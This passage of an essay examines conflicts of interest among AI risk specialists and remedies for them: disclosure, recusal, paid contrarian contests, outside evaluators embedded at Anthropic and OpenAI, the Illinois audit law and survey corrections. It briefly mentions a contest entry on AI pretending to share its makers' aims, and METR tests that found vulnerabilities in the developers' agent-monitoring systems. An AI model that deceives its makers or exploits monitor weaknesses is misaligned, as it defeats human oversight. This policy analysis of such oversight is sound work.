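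The claim that specialists profit from raising alarm is therefore weakest against employees with large shareholdings who warn about AI in public. Evan Hubinger, who presumably owns Anthropic shares, may be mistaken about extinction and enjoy the attention, but if he had been motivated by money, he would have put the risk well below 10% or given no estimate at all.

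## Remedies and what is known of their effect

Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares to address his conflict of interest, and Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors when a company was paying for their work. Divestment and disclosure are the usual remedies for conflicts of interest, but most complaints about AI risk specialists concern their convictions and social circle, which they cannot divest. Funders have also paid people to argue against their views, and developers have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices. Almost nobody has tested whether these measures make estimates of AI risk more accurate, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

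### Disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The hope is that listeners who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice by the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel morally freer to exaggerate, and they have a strategic reason to do so if they expect listeners to discount what they say.

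Suppose a specialist believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but her interests lead her to say 14%. Suppose also that when she has to disclose who pays her, she says 18%, and her listener subtracts two points. He ends up at 16%, which is further from her actual estimate than the 14% he would have accepted without the disclosure.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined the two motives for exaggerating, and disclosure backfired again. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect. The advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition would help less with forecasts of extinction, because clients can't find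 out which forecaster was right the way they can count the coins in a jar.

Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce its bad effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, where specialists' interests are more likely to bias their sincere opinions than to make them lie. A reader who learns that Coefficient Giving pays an author's salary can't tell whether to lower her estimate by one point or ten. Moore, who helped run the 2005 research, made a similar complaint about medicine in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*,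 and said people should focus more on eliminating conflicts than on just disclosing them.

Disclosure is more useful to researchers than to individual readers. Researchers could compare company-sponsored drug trials with other trials only because they could find out who had paid for each one. A public record of who funds and employs AI risk specialists would let them make a similar comparison. This is a reason to regret that Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most personal ties.

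### Recusal and divestment

A person with a conflict can withdraw from the decision (recusal) or give up the interest (divestment). Either does more to address the conflict than disclosing it, but neither affects self-selection. Selling shares also doesn't change a person's friendships or opinions.

Strict rules also change who takes part. If a government panel on AI risk excluded anyone with shares in an AI developer, most of Anthropic's staff would have to give up valuable shares to join, and few would. The panel would then lack people who had worked on the newest models. It could avoid this by letting them give evidence but not vote on the conclusions.

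Recusal can create bias if officials apply it to only one side. In *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, Lenzer (2016) reported that the FDA, the American drug regulator, had rejected advisers who raised concerns about the safety of drugs and devices, while relying on others with ties to industry. The agency could not name any adviser it had recused for being too enthusiastic about a product.

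A one-sided rule could have a large effect. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates for a panel, 30 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, 40 at 5% and 30 at 0.5%, which gives a mean of 8.2%. If officials excluded the first 30 as alarmists, the mean would fall to 3.1%. Excluding both the most and the least worried would be more even-handed, but the remaining 40 would all say 5%, and an outsider might mistake their agreement for a scientific consensus.

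### Whether a conviction is a conflict

Medical researchers disagree about whether rules on conflicts of interest should cover beliefs. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, say they should not. There is substantial evidence that money biases research at every stage, and they worry that a focus on personal beliefs, experience and intellectual commitments diverts attention from this bias. They cite a study in which 57% of a core group of clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict. Bero and Grundy still want beliefs managed, but separately, in a way that ensures that different interests are fairly represented and that people are accountable.

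Their opponents think that beliefs may bias judgement at least as much as money does. Lusk, in *Really?*, quotes a group that says "we are all conflicted" and should declare it. The group's example is an academic who often works for the World Health Organization. She may receive travel and research money, the connection helps her career, and the organization has stated positions on the subjects she writes about. Galea proposed a classification of non-financial conflicts in public health research. Bero and Grundy replied in *Not All Influences on Science Are Conflicts of Interest* (2018) that the label had become "ethical shorthand" for various separate problems.

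The World Health Organization example fits many AI risk specialists well. A researcher paid by a donor who is convinced that AI is dangerous has a financial interest as well as a belief, and Bero and Grundy's distinction would exempt only the belief.

A specialist's belief that AI is dangerous seems different from a financial conflict of interest, because the belief is the conclusion under examination. A salary is separate from that conclusion, so it can cast doubt on how someone reached it. If a panel disqualified everyone who put the risk above 10%, its finding that the risk was below 10% would be worthless. There is evidence that money biases research, but it doesn't show that beliefs bias research less. Financial bias is easier to study, because researchers can often look up who paid for a trial, while hardly anyone records what the investigators believed before they began.

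Fair representation would also do more than recusal to address Cremer and Kemp's complaint that one set of values dominates the field. A panel could include people who give more weight to present harms, or who reject longtermism. But whoever decides how many seats each outlook gets will also have views on these questions.

### Paying for contrary arguments

Sempere feared that few people are paid to look for reasons AI won't cause a catastrophe. One possible remedy is for funders to pay for this work. In 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a competition for work challenging its fundamental assumptions about AI. Open Philanthropy (2022) welcomed this openness to criticism and announced that it would hold its own contest. By the time that contest began in March 2023, the Future Fund's competition was defunct. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered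 $225,000 in six prizes, much less than the Future Fund had offered, and hoped that people who had begun entries for the earlier competition would publish them.

It received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the six that won.

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
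| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap ahead of its good behaviour |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of pretending to share its makers' aims by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI takeover based on comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step affects forecasts of AI risk |

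Several of these entries attack standard parts of the case for catastrophe, so the money went to contrary arguments. Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had not funded the tournament, but by the time of the award it had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later research. An organisation that only wanted to hear that AI was dangerous would be very unlikely to reward a study in which superforecasters thought extinction from AI so unlikely.

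It is unclear whether the entries changed anyone's mind, because Schukraft reported no estimates from before or after the contest. The judges disagreed with the conclusions of some entries they rewarded, but liked how clearly they were argued. Schukraft thought a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Open Philanthropy could have learned more by asking each judge for a probability of catastrophe before and after reading the entries.

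The contest was also small. The prizes averaged about $1,700 per entry, too little to pay a capable sceptic for more than a week or two. The whole $225,000 would have employed one person for just over 13 months at the $200,000 a year that Epoch offered the leader of FrontierMath. A permanent team of sceptics would find more objections than a single contest, but it would depend on the same donor and might have an interest in never being persuaded.

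### Evaluators inside the developers

Developers who judge the safety of their own models have a strong motive to reassure themselves. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

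Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks and practices, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories they agreed on beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was cut (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

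OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can talk to only some staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI calls this a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

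Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed.

There is some evidence that outside evaluation can at least find faults. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk from AI that automates AI research, and said it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updates* also describe two three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor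 their own AI agents, both of which found new vulnerabilities.

None of this shows that a developer has delayed a model because of an evaluator's findings, or how biased the developers were to begin with. To measure that bias, a developer's staff and the evaluators could each record a judgement about the same models before seeing the other's. If they disagreed about ten models, and disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the staff would be more reassuring about nine or more only about 1% of the time. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation for such a result, but the result would not show which side was right.

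The evaluators differ in what they have to gain. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own conditions are that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The choice of Accenture seems inconsistent with these conditions.

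METR takes no money from AI developers. Other donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But it grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which is part of the AI risk field, so its staff may expect to find danger. A reassuring finding from METR therefore deserves more weight than an alarming one, and a critical finding from Accenture deserves more weight than a favorable one. A developer that let both examine the same model would be more believable than one that used either alone.

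### Audits required by law

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so a company can end it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rule takes effect in January 2028 and covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most computing-intensive models. The state House passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*).

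| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic can require narrow cuts |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More restrictive than METR's |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | The developer can cut trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the cuts |

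The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the next year's auditor. If the audit fee is $2 million and a harsh report raises the chance that the developer will change auditors from 10% to 40%, publishing that report costs the auditor $600,000 in expected fees for the following year alone. The legislature could have reduced this pressure by letting a state agency choose the auditor.

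According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor, whose organisation supported the bill, says people broadly expect that developers could use the four largest accounting firms as auditors. These firms sell many other services, and the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify a firm. Earlier American reforms separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms because of the same kind of conflict.

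The audit also covers only whether a developer complies with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. The developer writes that framework and decides which model abilities count as dangerous. If it set the threshold so high that no model reached it, the auditor could find full compliance without anyone having shown that the models were safe. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban is therefore better suited to catching lies than the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found in their experiments.

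### Repairing the surveys

Statistical methods can stop self-selection from misleading readers, though they can't make anyone less biased. The easiest method is to invite people to a survey for reasons unrelated to their fear of AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does. This reduces self-selection into the survey but not into the field, and many of the additional respondents will have thought little about extinction.

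Reporting each group separately also helps. Suppose 200 specialists with a mean estimate of 30% and 800 other researchers with a mean of 10% answer a survey, giving an overall mean of 14%. If 400 specialists and 600 others reply the next year, the overall mean rises to 18% even though nobody has become more worried. For the same reason, surveys should report AI developers' staff separately from the rest of industry.

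Surveying the same people before and after they enter the field would be the best way to separate selection from learning, but the study would have to be large and run for years. If a university surveyed 5,000 students before they had encountered the arguments about AI risk, and 1% later became AI risk specialists, it would have 50 people to follow. If three-quarters of them dropped out, as happens between rounds of the EA survey, only 12 or 13 would remain, so researchers would need to pay participants well to stay in the study.

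Until someone runs such a study, an analyst can calculate how much selection would be needed to explain a result. Half the guests who answered the survey at the February 2026 summit put the risk at 25% or more. If, among everyone who might have attended and answered, people with such high estimates were at most k times as likely as the rest to do so, then selection multiplied the odds of a high estimate by at most k. The odds among the guests who answered were 1 to 1, so in the original group they were at least 1 to k, and the share with a high estimate was at least 1/(1 + k).

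| Largest plausible k | Share of the original group at 25% or more |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 50% |
| 3 | at least 25% |
| 10 | at least 9% |
| 50 | at least 2% |

This calculation assumes that nobody changed their estimate after joining the field. If some guests became worried only through their work, the original share could be lower than the table allows. And if k could be any size, the survey would provide almost no information about the original group. But the calculation makes a vague accusation more precise. A critic who thinks only 2% of the original group had such high estimates, and that selection explains the rest, has to defend a k of about 50. The critic can look for evidence of it in records of who applied, accepted and left.

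### Biases that these remedies miss

The remedies in use mostly concern money, especially developers' money. The Illinois law doesn't apply to a nonprofit that exaggerates a danger, and no auditor checks whether the field's main donor has judged the risk fairly. A disclosure form can list a researcher's partner and close friends, but it can't capture her wish to keep her colleagues' respect. Embedded evaluators from the same community don't correct for this either.

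Nobody routinely asks people who leave AI risk work whether they stopped believing in the danger, so their reasons go unrecorded. Research institutes could ask in an exit interview and publish the answers without names, at almost no cost.

The penalty for changing one's mind while still in the field is harder to remove. The policy writer on $120,000 would lose $40,000 a year if he had to leave the field after deciding that the danger was small. If he wrote up his reasons and won first prize in a contest like Open Philanthropy's, the prize would cover his lost pay for 15 months.
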